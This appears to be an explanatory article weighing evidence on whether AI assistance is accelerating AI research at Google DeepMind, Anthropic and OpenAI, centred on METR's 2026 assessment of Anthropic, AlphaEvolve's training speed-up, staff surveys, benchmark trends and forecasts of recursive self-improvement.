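Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that some AI companies count any help from AI in improving models, while others mean AI doing all the work. Brin's description of researchers and models working together fits the looser meaning, and a company can work that way without improving its models any faster than before.

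AI could also account for much of Google's progress without having sped it up, because improvements get harder to find. For example, if growth in DeepMind's index would have slowed from 0.091 points a month to 0.070 without AI, and AI's help added 0.021, the index would keep rising at the old rate. AI would then account for nearly a quarter of the rise.

Kavukcuoglu's statement is harder to reconcile with the report, since he credits AI with a faster pace. DeepMind might have sped up after the report came out. By the time of the interview, Google had released three more versions of Gemini 4, called Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. But more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because each one may be a smaller improvement.

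Both sides also have incentives to reach the conclusions they do. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google's parent company expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and claims of accelerating progress help to justify that spending. The safety report rates the risk from AI speeding up AI research as low for now, which would be harder to defend if research had sped up. The report is still the better evidence because it is based on numbers. Google's published data support the claim that AI helps to build Gemini, but not yet the claim that AI has made Gemini improve faster.

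### AlphaEvolve's 1%

Google has measured one of AI's contributions to its models, and it was small. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent made a piece of code that multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Playtech.ro.

AlphaEvolve made one piece of Google's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of the code's own running time, so that code must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, a 1% saving equals less than three days of progress. Google would need about 70 such savings every six months to keep up that pace through AlphaEvolve alone.

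This was one early discovery, and agents have improved a lot since. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to design hardware and to schedule work in its data centers. But AlphaEvolve's gain was unusually easy to measure, because anyone can time a piece of code. Nobody knows how much time an agent saves when it talks a researcher out of a bad experiment.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project. They interviewed about 15 staff and saw data on computing power, headcount, AI use and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

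METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

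The result depends on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. That is harder to argue once the data include the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

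METR says its estimate could be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too low because the index sometimes misses improvements that matter in practice. Model 2, one of the unreleased models, seems to be an example. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the index, about a month's progress, but far surpassed Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

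METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is twice as fast as before, that would mean AI's help alone made it about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. It is much more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

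METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own estimate, because METR had nothing to sell and hadn't expected a large speed-up. But it is still an expert judgment, based mostly on data that nobody outside the two organizations can examine.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report themselves

Anthropic has also published its own estimates, some of them in system cards, the documents AI companies publish about the testing of a new model. Some of the estimates measure how much faster research is going, and others measure how much faster benchmark scores are rising.

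| Assessment in 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version of the same report | Just under 2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's benchmark estimate, November | 1.9 times |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions of the August report differ. In the private version, Anthropic said its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore literally true, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

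METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

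In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized the report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. Staff polls have since produced much larger numbers. In October, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, which The Indian Express says is double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the 12-fold gain were real, most of the extra work would have had to run into some other limit, since the models improved only about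 twice as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a lower estimate from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge. The company reports eight times as much code per person, and Kwa calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. The result depends on how much research benefits from extra code. If 1% more code leads to 0.33% more research, eight times the code doubles the research. Kwa also assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025, which is doubtful, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

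OpenAI's figures show growing use of AI in research more clearly than faster progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI said this coincided with more use of Codex and more available compute. Agents contributed at every stage of research but rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

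In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra rated the model's ability to help improve AI as "High", according to therandomarchivist. That rating describes what the model can do, but a company with a very capable model could still progress slowly if it is short of chips.

### Trends outside the companies

Public benchmarks show a smaller or earlier speed-up. When METR included models from every developer in its analysis of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 figure less reliable.

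The figure of 1.4 is close to the 1.3 from DeepMind's own index, but the two aren't directly comparable. DeepMind compared the months since April 2026 with an earlier period that may already have included some fast months, which would make any speed-up look smaller.

Growth in METR's time horizons sped up earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a 2026 update to METR's tasks, puts the growth at about ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The old rate was 3.3 times a year, or one doubling every seven months. METR already suspected in its original paper, based on only six data points, that the faster pace began in 2024. Claude Code didn't come out until February 2025, so coding agents can't have started that speed-up.

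The post suggests another cause. AI companies had begun to use much more compute for the reinforcement learning stage of training. If this stage uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it tenfold without buying more chips, by moving compute from elsewhere. A second tenfold increase would use all of its training compute. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of training compute.

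Growth in time horizons hadn't sped up again by early 2026. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the margin of error, and roughly on trend at 80%. Later models have been too good for METR's old tasks to measure reliably, so time horizons are little help in checking Anthropic's speed-up since then.

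### Separating AI's help from chips and staff

AI companies have gained better agents, more chips and more staff at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a speed-up. Suppose a company doubles the compute for its experiments, hires 40% more researchers and gives them all coding agents, and then finds improvements twice as fast. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers alone, the new staff explain a 1.4-fold gain and agents must have added another 43%. If progress depends equally on researchers and compute (say, on the square root of each), the new staff and chips explain a 1.67-fold gain and agents added only 20%. Nobody has reliably measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

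Growth in compute explains a speed-up only if compute has been growing faster than before. AI companies were already buying many more chips each year in 2024, so growth in compute was already contributing to the earlier pace of progress. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic because it had the company's figures. Outsiders don't have these figures for Google, so they can't check its claim that investment and compute explain Argon's high score.

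The causes also reinforce one another. Agents make additional chips more useful because they can set up and monitor more experiments than people can. OpenAI's record number of experiments may therefore have depended on both Codex and the extra compute, in which case it would make little sense to credit each with a separate share. Revenue from coding tools also pays for more chips and staff, so AI can speed up research even where it does none of it.

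Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, say it is unclear how much AI is speeding up research. Better reporting would help. AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. The number of improvements from AI's ideas would be especially useful to know, because extra chips can make more experiments possible but can't produce the ideas for them.

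### When laboratory staff expect full self-improvement

Many people at the leading laboratories expect a larger change soon. The consulting firm Gladstone AI interviewed researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere for an October 2026 report. Most thought recursive self-improvement could begin within three to 12 months, or between January and October 2027, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*, a Chinese news report. Their answers depend on what they meant by the term, since on the looser definition it has already begun. Researchers who agree to such interviews may also be more worried or more excited than their colleagues.

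Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks that full self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). One reason is models' results on TasteVal, a benchmark that tests whether they can design good experiments and read the results correctly. It has eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data, and compares models with 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt, and models' scores for this skill have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

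TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose which problem to work on. People still make that decision, among others, at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times reports a similar limit at Anthropic. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's work on developing models, meaning that it can complete most of a task under human supervision after a person gives it a high-level instruction.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of these limits changed several times during the project. Forecasts by people close to the work have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of change. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true at Anthropic six to 12 months late, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according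 to thezvi.
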